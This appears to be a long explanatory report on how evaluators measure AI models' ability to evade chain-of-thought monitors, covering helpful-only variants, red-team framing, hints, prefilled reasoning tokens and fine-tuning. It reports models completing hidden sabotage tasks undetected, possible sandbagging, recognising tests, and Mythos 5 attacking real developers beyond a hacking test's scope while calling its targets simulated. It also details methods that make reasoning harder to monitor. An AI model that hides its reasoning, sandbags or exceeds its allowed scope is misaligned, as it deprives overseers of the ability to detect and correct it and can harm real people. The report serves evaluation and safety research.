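When evaluators say they tested a model with "safeguards off", they usually mean instead that its classifiers were off. Classifiers are separate systems that developers put around deployed models to scan for dangerous requests and block them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks in July 2026 with the classifiers off, to see the models' raw capabilities.

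Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one of these triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. An evaluator who left the safeguards on could therefore end up measuring Opus 4.8 in some runs.

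Harmlessness training changes a model's weights, so the model can still refuse after the classifiers are removed. This probably explains why Mythos 5.2 refused most of AISI's sandbox runs with its safeguards off. An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview shows that refusals can come from the model itself. Anthropic strongly amplified a feature linked to unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login details it had no permission to use. The model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

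Developers' wording can obscure this distinction. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, yet reports in the same document that it refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also defines the helpful-only version as the one without any safeguards. "Safeguards" refers to classifiers in the first case but includes harmlessness training in the second, so "no safeguards" next to an evasion score doesn't mean that the model was willing to take the test.

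### Biology scores for two versions of Astra

OpenAI published scores for both the standard and the helpful-only version of Astra on four biology tests. In each, the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Standard | Helpful-only | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | Standard |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Helpful-only |
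| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | Helpful-only |
| Which of five proteins binds to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | Neither |

The helpful-only version of Astra did better than the standard version on two tests, worse on one and the same on the last. If refusals had been holding the standard version back, the helpful-only version should have done better fairly consistently. The differences are also small. On the coronavirus test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, between the two versions of Astra. Neither version of Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold for concern on any of the four tests.

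OpenAI gives no refusal rates for these tests. The standard version may have refused so rarely that the helpful-only version could not score higher by complying more, in which case the differences could be chance. Or refusals may have lowered the standard version's scores while the helpful-only version was weaker in other ways. The two versions were trained differently, and a developer may put less work into a version it never plans to sell, so a helpful-only model can score lower because it is less capable.

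On the protein test, OpenAI used the higher of the two scores in its table. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets chance push the result up. If two versions are equally able and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher score will on average exceed their true ability by

σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

A helpful-only version is far more useful when the standard version refuses almost everything. Anthropic tests whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, so Anthropic tested the helpful-only version, which fell well short of the ability needed. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

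### Evasion tests on helpful-only versions

Few results of this kind are public for evasion tests. The clearest come from Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, the production version completed the side task undetected in about 4–5% of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning. This was the highest rate Anthropic had seen, but the model had refused some kinds of task more often than other models had, so its real ability could have been much higher.

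Anthropic checked this by running the helpful-only version, which did slightly worse than the production version, and by trying prompts that reduced refusals, which did not improve stealth. On the tasks that Mythos Preview tended to refuse, no model Anthropic tested succeeded undetected. In the earlier formula, r, the success rate the model would have had on the runs it refused, was therefore probably close to zero, and the true score was close to the lower bound. Reporting only the conditional evasion rate, which drops the refused runs, would have overstated the model's ability.

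Anthropic also compared the versions on Minimal-LinuxBench, which hides side tasks in work on high-stakes software systems. With reasoning mode off, the production version completed 69 of about 200 side tasks, counting both detected and undetected completions, and the helpful-only version had broadly similar results. This sample is too small to reveal small differences. If each version attempted 200 tasks and completed about 35% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points.

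The helpful-only version's slightly lower score on SHADE-Arena may be chance, since successes were rare. But harmlessness training might also teach a model some discretion. Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a report on sabotage risk that its training had probably discouraged Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It has since acknowledged inadvertently influencing Mythos Preview's reasoning during training. If some of this pressure came with harmlessness training, a helpful-only version would have had less of it and might write more openly about a harmful side task. This is speculative, but if it is right, removing refusals also removes some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

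The 2025 report also covers a test in which models had to do machine-learning research badly without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic writes in its summary that Opus 4 was about as good at this as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but according to the appendix, the model tested was a helpful-only variant of Opus 4. Anthropic thus assumed that the result carried over to the standard version, and it reported no score for that version that would let readers check.

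Refusal was the main obstacle in some tests but not all. In the same report, Opus 4 evaded the monitor on SHADE-Arena in 26% of runs when it could reason out of the monitor's view, and in none when the monitor could read its reasoning trace. It kept mentioning the side task in the trace even though Anthropic had told it not to. A helpful-only version would probably have mentioned it too, because the standard version was already attempting the task.

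### Telling the model that the test is authorised

Most outside evaluators can't get a helpful-only model, but they can change the prompt. With red-team framing, they tell the model that it is in a red-team exercise, in which a group plays the attacker to test defences. They add that someone responsible has approved the exercise and that the results will make AI safer. This framing is free, doesn't change the model's weights, and is usually true. If a model refused because it thought the side task was real sabotage, the framing gives it a reason to reconsider.

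Models differ in how readily they accept such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The same framing would probably raise Mythos 5.1's attempt rate more, so a comparison of the two models' evasion scores would partly measure how readily they accept the claim. The framing can also increase refusals. When Claude 4.5 models refused ordinary coding requests, Anthropic suspected that they were reacting to users who justified a request in advance, as this framing does. Evaluators can check for both problems by reporting the attempt rate with and without the framing.

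The bigger concern is how the model behaves once it has agreed. If it believes that nothing is at stake, it may treat the task as a game and hide its reasoning carelessly. The framing also reveals that the task is a test, which a model trying to look harmless would otherwise have to work out. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A model told that it is in a test of evasion can infer that a low score would serve both aims.

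A model can also become more willing to act when it believes it is in a test. In AISI's July hacking tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to iTnews, the model reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise.

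Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its claim that the targets were simulated may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause, so the incident doesn't show how much red-team framing would increase a model's effort. It does show that evaluators who tell a model that everything is an exercise need to make sure this is true. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

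Framing can also affect the monitor. Evaluators normally remove the prompt from the transcript, but the model may repeat in its reasoning that it is in an authorised test. One monitor might treat this as an admission and flag the run, while another might accept it as an innocent explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Either way, the score would depend on a remark the model might never make in ordinary use.

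Evaluators can reduce this problem by using the same framing in the innocent runs, where the model has no side task. Otherwise, the monitor could tell the two groups apart just by looking for mentions of a test. Evaluators can also delete those mentions and have the monitor score the transcripts again. If the score changed a lot, that would mean the first score mostly measured how the monitor reacts to the framing.

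### Models that already suspect a test

A model may suspect it is being tested even without the red-team framing. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It didn't necessarily believe that it was, but the framing can't add much suspicion in a model like this. That weakens the argument against using the framing because it makes models suspect a test.

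Models also react to being monitored. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them they were being monitored. Tests that instruct models to evade a monitor usually have to mention it, so they may also cause models to write less reasoning. That could raise a model's evasion score even if it did not try to conceal anything.

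Models recognise tests more often than their written remarks suggest. Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's internal activity, as well as its text, for signs that it was aware of being tested, using simulated conversations whose scenarios never mentioned an evaluation. It found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model hadn't written anything about being tested. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

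The 7.6% is a share of turns, so it isn't directly comparable to AISI's 96% for Mythos 5.2, which is a share of whole runs. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a 20-turn conversation would have a 79% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.924²⁰). Real turns aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

Models may also be able to recognise a test even if they don't do so unprompted. AISI found in its study of research sabotage that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to.

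Researchers disagree about what to do with results from models that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it didn't trust the model's behaviour to be representative because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

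If a model hides its plan from a monitor in an evasion test, it has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have seen no reason to try.

### Applying the results to the deployed model

A successful evasion under red-team framing is good evidence about the deployed model, because the weights are the same. Users can also write that their request is part of an authorised test, so the deployed model could encounter the same framing. The developer's classifiers might still block the request, but they wouldn't make the model less able to hide its reasoning.

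When a helpful-only version succeeds, there is a little more room for doubt. The deployed version might lack the skill, but only if harmlessness training removed the ability and not just the willingness to use it. Evaluators can test this on tasks that both versions attempt. If their conditional evasion rates are similar there, it is reasonable to use the helpful-only version's results to fill in the runs that the standard version refused:

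P ≈ es + (1 − e)h

Here h is the helpful-only version's success rate on the refused tasks, weighted by how often the standard version refused each one. For Mythos 5.2 in AISI's weakest sandbox, es was about 16% and the refusal rate about 64%. If h had been 20%, the estimate would be 0.162 + 0.64 × 0.20, or about 29%. That would be much more informative than a range from 16% to 80%.

Failures are weaker evidence of what the original model can do than successes are. A helpful-only version may have lost some skill, and a model that knows it is in a test may not have tried its best. Failure with both methods is stronger evidence than failure with either one alone, because the two have different weaknesses. But neither method gives the model practice at controlling its reasoning, and a willing model may still announce its plan.

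Like other instructed tests, neither method measures how often the deployed model would choose to hide something.

Anthropic was only moderately confident that Mythos Preview could not keep secrets well enough to evade detection during its alignment assessment, even though results from a helpful-only version and from prompts that reduced refusals supported that conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had not fine-tuned the model on these tasks, so it could not rule out sandbagging.

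## Experiments that add hints, examples and step-by-step guidance

A model that complies with an evasion test can still fail because it chose a poor method. In one SHADE-Arena side task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them somewhere conspicuous while Sol chose subtler places. A monitor that read only the models' actions therefore caught Astra more often. OpenAI attributed this to Astra being worse at hiding the leak, not less inclined to hide it.

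Evaluators can check for under-elicitation by giving the model a method and seeing how far its score rises. They can offer a hint, a worked example or step-by-step instructions. If they control how the model generates text, they can also write the first words of its reasoning. If a little help raises the score a lot, the unaided score understated the model's ability. If the score doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the help may have been the wrong kind.

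Different kinds of help can affect different parts of the evasion score. Instructions for the side task make the model more likely to finish it, and an example of reasoning that leaves out the plan makes the model more likely to keep the plan out of its own trace. Evaluators should run a version that replaces the help with irrelevant text of the same length, because a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour by itself.

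### The first words of the reasoning

The most detailed experiment of this kind, by Van Deventer and colleagues in October 2026, used only harmless instructions. The researchers told four open models to reason in capitals, in Spanish or in leetspeak (digits in place of similar-looking letters), number each sentence, begin or end each sentence with a set word, avoid the first person, or leave out a given word. They scored each response from 0 to 1. For capitals, the score was the share of letters that were capitals, so ordinary prose scored about 0.03.

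Most of the questions were easy. Of the 240 question-instruction pairs, 224 used common-sense or school science questions. Controllability decreases with difficulty, so scores would probably be lower on harder questions.

The researchers first added worked examples, each showing a different question with reasoning that followed the same instruction. When they presented the example as an earlier exchange in the conversation, GLM-5.2's average compliance rose from 50.0% to 64.4%, closing 29% of the gap to full compliance. The other three models, OLMo-3.1-32B and two versions of Qwen3, improved on some instructions but hardly at all on capitals, where compliance stayed between 3% and 5%.

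The problem was the habitual opening described earlier, because a worked example is little help if the model's first word already breaks the rule. Without any instruction, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability of being its first token. An instruction lowered that only to 99.40%, and most of the difference went to "Alright", which also breaks a rule about capitals.

The researchers then blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as first tokens and let the models choose another opening. Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 0.078 to 0.254, and adding a worked example raised it to 0.490. OLMo's score rose from 0.029 to 0.225 with blocking, and to 0.374 with the example added. A worked example alone had raised OLMo's score only to about 0.06, so the example helped far more once the model could not open in its usual way.

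In a separate set of runs, the researchers wrote the first one to 64 tokens of compliant text themselves and scored only what the model wrote afterwards. The table gives Qwen3-32B's scores on five of the eight instructions.

| Instruction | No help | Worked example | Usual opening blocked | Example and blocking | One token supplied | 64 tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write in capitals | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
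| Write in leetspeak | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Number each sentence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Avoid the first person | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Leave out a given word | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The leetspeak row is the clearest evidence that failing at the first word does not mean a model is generally unable to do the task. Supplying a single token brought Qwen3-32B's score to 0.87. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so one token can carry at most log₂(151,936), or about 17 bits, of information. That is far too little to teach a model leetspeak, so Qwen3-32B must already have known how to write it.

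An ordinary test could easily miss such an ability. Even if each run had a 0.25% chance of starting correctly, which is the upper limit given earlier, there would be a 78% chance (0.9975¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 runs did. An evaluator would then see 100 failures from a model that can mostly follow the instruction once it has started correctly.

Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that a wrong opening may set a pattern that the model then continues. A supplied opening could raise compliance in the same way, by giving the model a style to copy. But copying can't fully explain the effect, because models complied more with both the opening and the instruction than with the opening alone.

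GLM-5.2 also fits the explanation. It was the most controllable of the four models from the start, and its openings varied more. Its most common opening, "The question", began 78% of its traces without an instruction and 30% with one.

A model can begin a trace with an ordinary opening such as "Okay" and still leave its motive out of everything that follows, which is worrying for monitoring. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore think current benchmarks may understate how much control models have later in a trace.

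### Instructions to leave something out

Supplying 64 tokens of compliant text helped much less with leaving out a word, the instruction closest to evasion. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.03 to 0.98 on capitals but only from 0.25 to 0.32 on leaving out a word (the starting score in those runs was slightly lower than in the table). OLMo did not improve at all.

One likely reason is that the supplied text contained almost no information about the rule, since a passage without a certain word looks like any other. A passage in capitals, by contrast, shows the model what to do next. The instruction to avoid the first person falls between these two cases. Supplying one token made little difference to Qwen3-32B, but 64 tokens were enough to establish an impersonal style and raised its score from 0.09 to 0.71.

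Scores also depend on how lapses are counted. A trace gets zero if it uses the forbidden word even once, while a trace that lapses in capitals loses credit only for the letters involved. If a model has a 2% chance of slipping in each sentence, a 50-sentence trace has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of avoiding the forbidden word throughout. The same rate of slips would lower a capitals score by about 2%. Stricter scoring suits a test of concealment, because one revealing sentence can be enough for a monitor, but it makes the two kinds of score hard to compare.

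Models may also fail partly because they begin by restating the constraint, and naming the forbidden word already breaks it. Van Deventer and colleagues told the models not to mention the constraint, but earlier models often did so anyway.

Worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on leaving out a word from 0.30 to 0.53, a larger gain than supplied openings produced. They also raised its score on avoiding the first person from 0.13 to 0.59, though a supplied opening of 64 tokens did somewhat better on that task. Hints can therefore improve omission, but an evaluator who tried only supplied openings would have missed most of the improvement on leaving out a word.

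The two abilities don't seem to develop together either. Across twelve models, scores on the six instructions about adding or restyling text had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another and −0.29 with scores on the two omission instructions. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 on reasoning in Spanish and 0.00 on leaving out a word, while MiniMax-M3 scored 0.05 and 0.43 on the same two tasks. These correlations are rough because they come from only twelve models, and the study did not test deliberate evasion, but they make it risky to infer anything about concealment from how much a hint helps with capitals. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting omission scores separately.

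### Guidance in OpenAI's sabotage tests

In OpenAI's codebase sabotage test, Astra and Sol worked on a real coding task, continuing from an employee's session, and also had a side task such as disabling monitoring. OpenAI simulated the relevant services so that nothing real was at risk. In the guided condition, the models received step-by-step instructions for one way to complete the side task. In the unguided condition, they received only the goal and had to explore the system to find a way. In both conditions, OpenAI told them to hide the side task.

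The effect of guidance depended on what the monitor could read. Against a monitor that read only the reasoning, Astra evaded detection substantially more often than Sol, and its advantage was especially clear with guidance and at lower reasoning effort. Monitors that could read the actions caught far more of the sabotage. A specialised monitor that read everything caught almost all of it, though OpenAI describes one guided run in which Astra evaded that monitor.

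This pattern makes sense because the guidance covered how to do the side task, not how to hide it. A model given the steps doesn't have to work out a plan, so it has less to write down that could reveal the task. It still has to take visible actions to achieve the same result.

OpenAI's sandbox test had the same two conditions and used 40 coding tasks across ten deliberately vulnerable sandboxes. Astra sometimes evaded the reasoning monitor even without guidance, but a monitor that read the full transcript caught every successful escape in both conditions.

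Guidance can raise an evasion score without improving concealment. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 side tasks unguided, and the monitor misses ten of them. With guidance it completes 80, and the monitor misses 40. The evasion score, measured as the share of all runs that succeed unnoticed, rises from 10% to 40%, but the monitor still misses half of the completed tasks. If evaluators report completion and detection rates separately for each condition, readers can see which changed.

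Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched setting that allowed reasoning, with or without guidance, so part of its advantage may come from writing less rather than from better control over what it wrote. But writing less doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, because in the guided runs where Astra completed the sabotage and evaded the reasoning monitor, its average trace grew longer as the reasoning budget increased.

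A guided test also commits the model to the evaluator's strategy. If that strategy is easy to detect, a model that could have found a subtler one may follow the instructions and get caught. The low evasion rates against full-transcript monitors therefore don't establish an upper limit on how often Astra could evade them with better advice or a plan of its own.

Which condition is more realistic depends on the deployment. The unguided condition resembles an agent new to a system, while the guided one is closer to an agent that already knows the system, perhaps from reading the documentation or working in the same codebase for weeks. Developers who use models as in-house coding agents have good reason to take the guided results seriously.

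### The same two models in two controllability tests

Even without deliberate hints, a test's wording and choice of questions can help or hinder a model. As noted earlier, AISI and OpenAI reported very different controllability scores for Sol and Astra.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% | 44.8 points |
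| AISI | 48% | 93% | 45 points |
| Difference between tests | 31.9 points | 32.1 points | |

Astra scored about 45 percentage points higher than Sol on both tests, and both models scored about 32 points higher on AISI's test than on OpenAI's. If both organisations tested the same versions, the 32-point gap can't reflect a difference in ability, so changing the test had about 70% as much effect on the score as changing the model.

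The gaps in the two tests match closely partly because they are measured in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap is larger in OpenAI's test, where Astra's compliance rate was 3.8 times Sol's, compared with 1.9 times in AISI's. In odds (compliant responses for each non-compliant one), the gap is larger in AISI's test, where Astra's odds were about 14 times Sol's, compared with about 8 times in OpenAI's. Astra is much more controllable than Sol on all three measures.

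Random variation between samples is unlikely to explain the 32-point difference. Even if AISI had used only 50 samples per model, the margin of error on its 48% for Sol would be about 14 points. Differences in the samples' content are a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's figures come from difficult academic questions, eight types of instruction and a fixed range of trace lengths. OpenAI's system card, which also publishes AISI's result, doesn't describe AISI's questions, instructions or trace lengths. If AISI's traces were mostly shorter, compliance would have been easier for both models.

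The choice of instruction alone could explain the gap between AISI's and OpenAI's results. In the study by Van Deventer and colleagues, GLM-5.2 scored 0.19 when told to end every sentence with a set word and 0.79 when told to number its sentences. Adding a worked example raised its average by 14 points. The gap between AISI's and OpenAI's results is larger than the effect of that hint, but well within the range that different harmless instructions produce.

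凤凰网 reports that AISI's December work asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. If the test of Astra used similar instructions, the 93% score would be more worrying than the same score for writing in capitals.

Combining scores from the two tests would be misleading. Using Sol's score from AISI and Astra's from OpenAI would show an improvement of only 13 points, while doing the opposite would show 77. AISI had limited time, did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. AISI makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

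### Prompts tuned for another model

Evaluators who lack the time to write good hints can reuse someone else's. In its 2025 replication, METR used Google DeepMind's disguise instructions. DeepMind had tuned them on Gemini 2.0 Flash by having another model repeatedly rewrite them based on earlier attempts. METR did not repeat the tuning for the Claude models or GPT-4o.

METR acknowledges that the instructions may suit Gemini, the model they were tuned on, better than other models. They may have corrected mistakes that Gemini tends to make and Claude doesn't, without addressing the mistakes Claude makes. The instructions also came out best after many trials on Gemini, so some of their lead was probably due to chance and would disappear with any other model.

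This affects METR's finding that its monitors did about equally well against Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. Gemini was given instructions tailored to it, while Claude and GPT-4o were given instructions made for another model. If Claude and GPT-4o disguised their reasoning as well as Gemini despite that disadvantage, they may have been better at it. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because nobody tailored instructions to Claude or GPT-4o.

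For a fair comparison, evaluators would tune instructions separately for each model and then test every set on every model. Suppose monitors miss 20% of Claude's runs with the instructions tuned for Gemini and 35% with Claude's own. Using Gemini's instructions would then understate Claude's miss rate by 15 percentage points. Evaluators would need to do this only once, for a few pairs of models, to learn roughly how much to adjust the results of other tests that use borrowed instructions.

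Tuned prompts may fail to transfer between tasks as well as between models. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper on OpenAI's March benchmark, reports an automated search for prompts that would raise controllability. According to The Decoder, the prompts found helped with the instructions used in the search but hardly at all with new types of instruction. The paper concludes that optimising prompts did not meaningfully raise controllability.

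That result seemed to suggest that the models lacked the ability, but later experiments weakened this inference. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Arun Jose of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as showing that stronger prompts and worked examples can raise measured controllability. Jose describes such evaluations as "very under-elicited" in the post's title. Van Deventer and colleagues also found that blocking one or two words could help where examples had failed. These studies did not all use the same models, so they don't directly contradict the March result, but they show that one failed search for better prompts is weak evidence that none exists.

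The March search may also have focused on the wrong kind of help. The models followed similar instructions far more often in their answers than in their reasoning (61.9% against 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in figures that abhayesian quotes). A clearer explanation of the rule would therefore help little, but changing how their reasoning begins might remove the obstacle.

### The limits of hints

A score obtained with hints depends partly on the evaluator's skill. An example's position can matter as much as its content. GLM-5.2 left out a forbidden word in 49% of runs when Van Deventer and colleagues gave it only the instruction. The rate fell to 23% when they put a worked example in the user's message, but rose to 73% when they presented an example as an earlier exchange. An evaluator who tried only the user's message would have concluded that examples make this model worse. Qwen3-32B did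 better overall with the example in the user's message, so no single format was best for both models.

Help can also lower a model's score. Without help, GLM-5.2 scored 0.77 on numbering its sentences, but it scored 0.05 after the researchers supplied one compliant token. Evaluators should therefore also test models without help and not assume that the assisted score is higher.

Trying many hints and reporting only the best score has the opposite effect to under-elicitation, because it overstates what the model can do. If 20 hints are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average be about 1.9σ too high. With 100 runs per hint and a true rate of 50%, σ is five percentage points, so the highest score would be about nine points too high on average. Choosing the hint on one set of runs and measuring its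 effect on fresh ones removes this bias.

If a hint includes the side-task method, the cover story and a sample of suitable reasoning, success shows that the model can follow good advice, but it may not be able to come up with that advice itself. Evaluators can address this by increasing the help in stages and reporting the score at each one. If the model succeeds after a single-token hint, that is strong evidence that it already had the ability. Success after pages of instructions matters mainly if the model could get similar instructions in deployment, for example from a malicious user or another agent.

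Outside evaluators also can't use some of the most informative hints. Blocking a word requires control over how the model picks its tokens, and the interface Van Deventer and colleagues used for GLM-5.2 didn't allow this. They tried generating responses repeatedly and discarding those with the usual opening, but this was too inefficient. Closed models usually have the same restriction, so only their developers can run this check.

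Scores obtained with hints do not set an upper limit on what a model can do. Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 on numbering its sentences with the instruction alone, 0.00 with a worked example, 0.01 with its usual opening blocked and 0.00 with both. Supplying one token then raised its score to 0.79, though many evaluators would have concluded from the first four results that it could not do the task. In its assessment of Astra's dangerous capabilities, OpenAI similarly describes its results as a lower bound that different prompts, longer runs or further training might exceed.

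## Experiments that give models practice

Unlike hints, training changes a model's weights, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt can. Most adults who know the alphabet stumble the first time they recite it backwards and do much better after ten minutes of practice. Similarly, a model may have the skills to hide its reasoning but never have had to combine them, in which case a test that tells it to hide its reasoning measures its first attempt.

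Evaluators can tell lack of practice from lack of ability by training a copy of the model and repeating the test. If the training includes examples of evasion, a higher score may only mean that the model learned evasion from them. If the training covers something harmless, such as writing style, and the model still gets better at hiding a side task, it must already have had much of the skill. Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's habits, so a careful evaluator would also train a second copy on ordinary reasoning for the same length of time and check that its score stays the same.

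As with hints, a score that doesn't rise may only mean that the training was too short or covered the wrong thing.

### A few hundred harmless examples

In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models on 240 examples, which roughly tripled their average compliance with instructions about their reasoning. The gains varied widely by instruction and model. Compliance rose most on instructions to write entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase, to leave out certain words, and to add specified sentences. The two gpt-oss models gained more than the two Qwen3 models. In one case, the original gpt-oss-20b used the forbidden word "overlap" at the very end of its reasoning, while the trained version never used it.

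The training and test instructions came from separate benchmarks, but both included writing in capitals. Excluding that instruction lowers the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from instructions that the models had not practised in that form. However, the two benchmarks have similar structures, and Nishimura-Gasparian warns that the test may have differed less from the training than it appears.

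Some of the gains were of little use. Before training, gpt-oss-120b considered putting "meow" between its words, as instructed, but never did. After training, it inserted the word but no longer reasoned coherently. A benchmark that scores only compliance would count this as a success, although a model that reasons incoherently could not use such control to hide a difficult task. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy alongside compliance. In this study, training had mixed effects on accuracy.

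Training also generally reduced how often the models discussed their instructions, because the training examples contained no such discussion. In METR's 2025 experiment, monitors caught nearly every run because the models announced their plans. If a few hundred examples can make a model comment less on harmless instructions, they might also remove some of those announcements. Nishimura-Gasparian did not test this, or whether the extra control made the models harder to monitor.

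### Training a model to reason in different voices

In October 2026, Van Deventer and colleagues still described the link between controllability and monitorability as an open question. The following month, Yong and colleagues reported an experiment that tested it. They needed a model with far more control over its reasoning than existing open models had, so they trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematical reasoning in the voices of many different characters. The training data contained no hidden tasks or examples of evading a monitor. Researchers call such a model a model organism because they deliberately give it a suspected flaw to study it, much as biologists breed laboratory animals with a particular disease.

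Yong and colleagues then gave the original and trained models hidden side tasks. Some tests paired a mathematics or programming problem with one of METR's SHUSHCAST side tasks, and others paired a science question with a physics problem. Each model attempted every pair eight times with an instruction to hide its reasoning about the side task and eight times without that instruction. The monitor, GPT-5.5, read the main task and the model's reasoning, but not its actions or answers.

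The researchers measured monitorability with g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the true negative rate. They averaged it across tests and lengths of reasoning.

| | No instruction to hide | Instruction to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | Relatively little change |
| Trained model | 0.68 | 0.22 |

If the true negative rate was 95% throughout, these scores would mean that the monitor caught about 99% of the side tasks that the original model completed without the instruction, 72% of those that the trained model completed without it, and 23% of those that the trained model completed while following it.

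Training alone caused part of the fall. The trained model scored 0.26 lower than the original before anyone told it to hide anything, and the instruction lowered its score by another 0.46. The same instruction had little effect on the original model, so an evaluator who tested only that model would probably have concluded that it could not hide its reasoning. But it was able to after training that never mentioned hiding. This is direct evidence that telling a model to hide its reasoning can understate how well it could do so after modest training.

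Recall counts only the side tasks a model completed, so the trained model did not get its low score by avoiding them. In the programming tests, both models completed between 95% and 97% of the side tasks with or without the instruction. In the mathematics tests without the instruction, the original model completed 35% and the trained model 32%.

Shorter reasoning explains only part of the difference. The trained model tended to write less, which gives a monitor less to read, but it was also harder to monitor when the researchers compared traces of similar length. On the physics tests, raising the reasoning effort of the monitor, GPT-5.5, from low to extra-high increased g-mean² only from 0.53 to 0.56 for traces of 250 to 499 tokens that the trained model wrote under the hiding instruction. A different monitor might have done better.

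In four other tests, which had no side task, a hint, a piece of remembered advice or a misleading suggestion could influence the model's answer, and the monitor had to decide from the reasoning whether this had happened. When the researchers told the trained model to hide the influence, g-mean² often fell almost to zero. On the test with remembered advice, the original model's g-mean² had been close to 1.

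The averages probably make hiding look easier than it would be for most serious misconduct. Yong and colleagues weighted them by the number of completed side tasks. Judging by the number of pairs and the completion rates, the programming tests would have contributed nearly four times as many completed tasks as the mathematics tests. The programming side tasks were mostly simple operations, such as changing a file, which take little written reasoning. A monitor that also read the model's actions would have been more likely to catch them.

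### A low controllability score with a large effect

The trained model did not control its reasoning especially well by the usual measure. In the comparison of training variants, the initial version followed about 22% of the harmless instructions in CoT-Control, and a better-tuned one followed about 23%. These scores are not far above 15.4%, the maximum OpenAI reported for current models in March 2026, when it judged a major risk to monitoring unlikely. The scores come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but they make a low average controllability score much less reassuring.

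One explanation is that the average combines very different instructions. Training greatly improved compliance with instructions to leave out words, which resembles concealment. Some other instructions remained difficult, but a model can avoid mentioning a side task without being able to do things like put "meow" between its words.

CoT-Control uses harmless instructions for a good reason. In a discussion of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, one author explained that current models lack the motivation to pursue harmful side tasks and, even when given a reason, may fail at them because they are unreliable or report honestly. Testing harmless instructions avoids those problems, but it assumes that a model's control over harmless features of its reasoning is informative about its control when pursuing a hidden goal. Yong and colleagues' results support that assumption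 for one kind of training. They also suggest that the size of a controllability score is a poor guide to how much a monitor will miss.

The training that improved control also made the model less capable. The first trained version answered only 1.33% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition correctly. Tuning raised this to 43.33%, but the trained models still lost some ability. Developers would be unlikely to release a model with such a loss, so the experiment is better evidence of what gpt-oss-20b could do than of how a commercial model will behave. The researchers don't know why practice at adopting a voice carried over to leaving out a side task.

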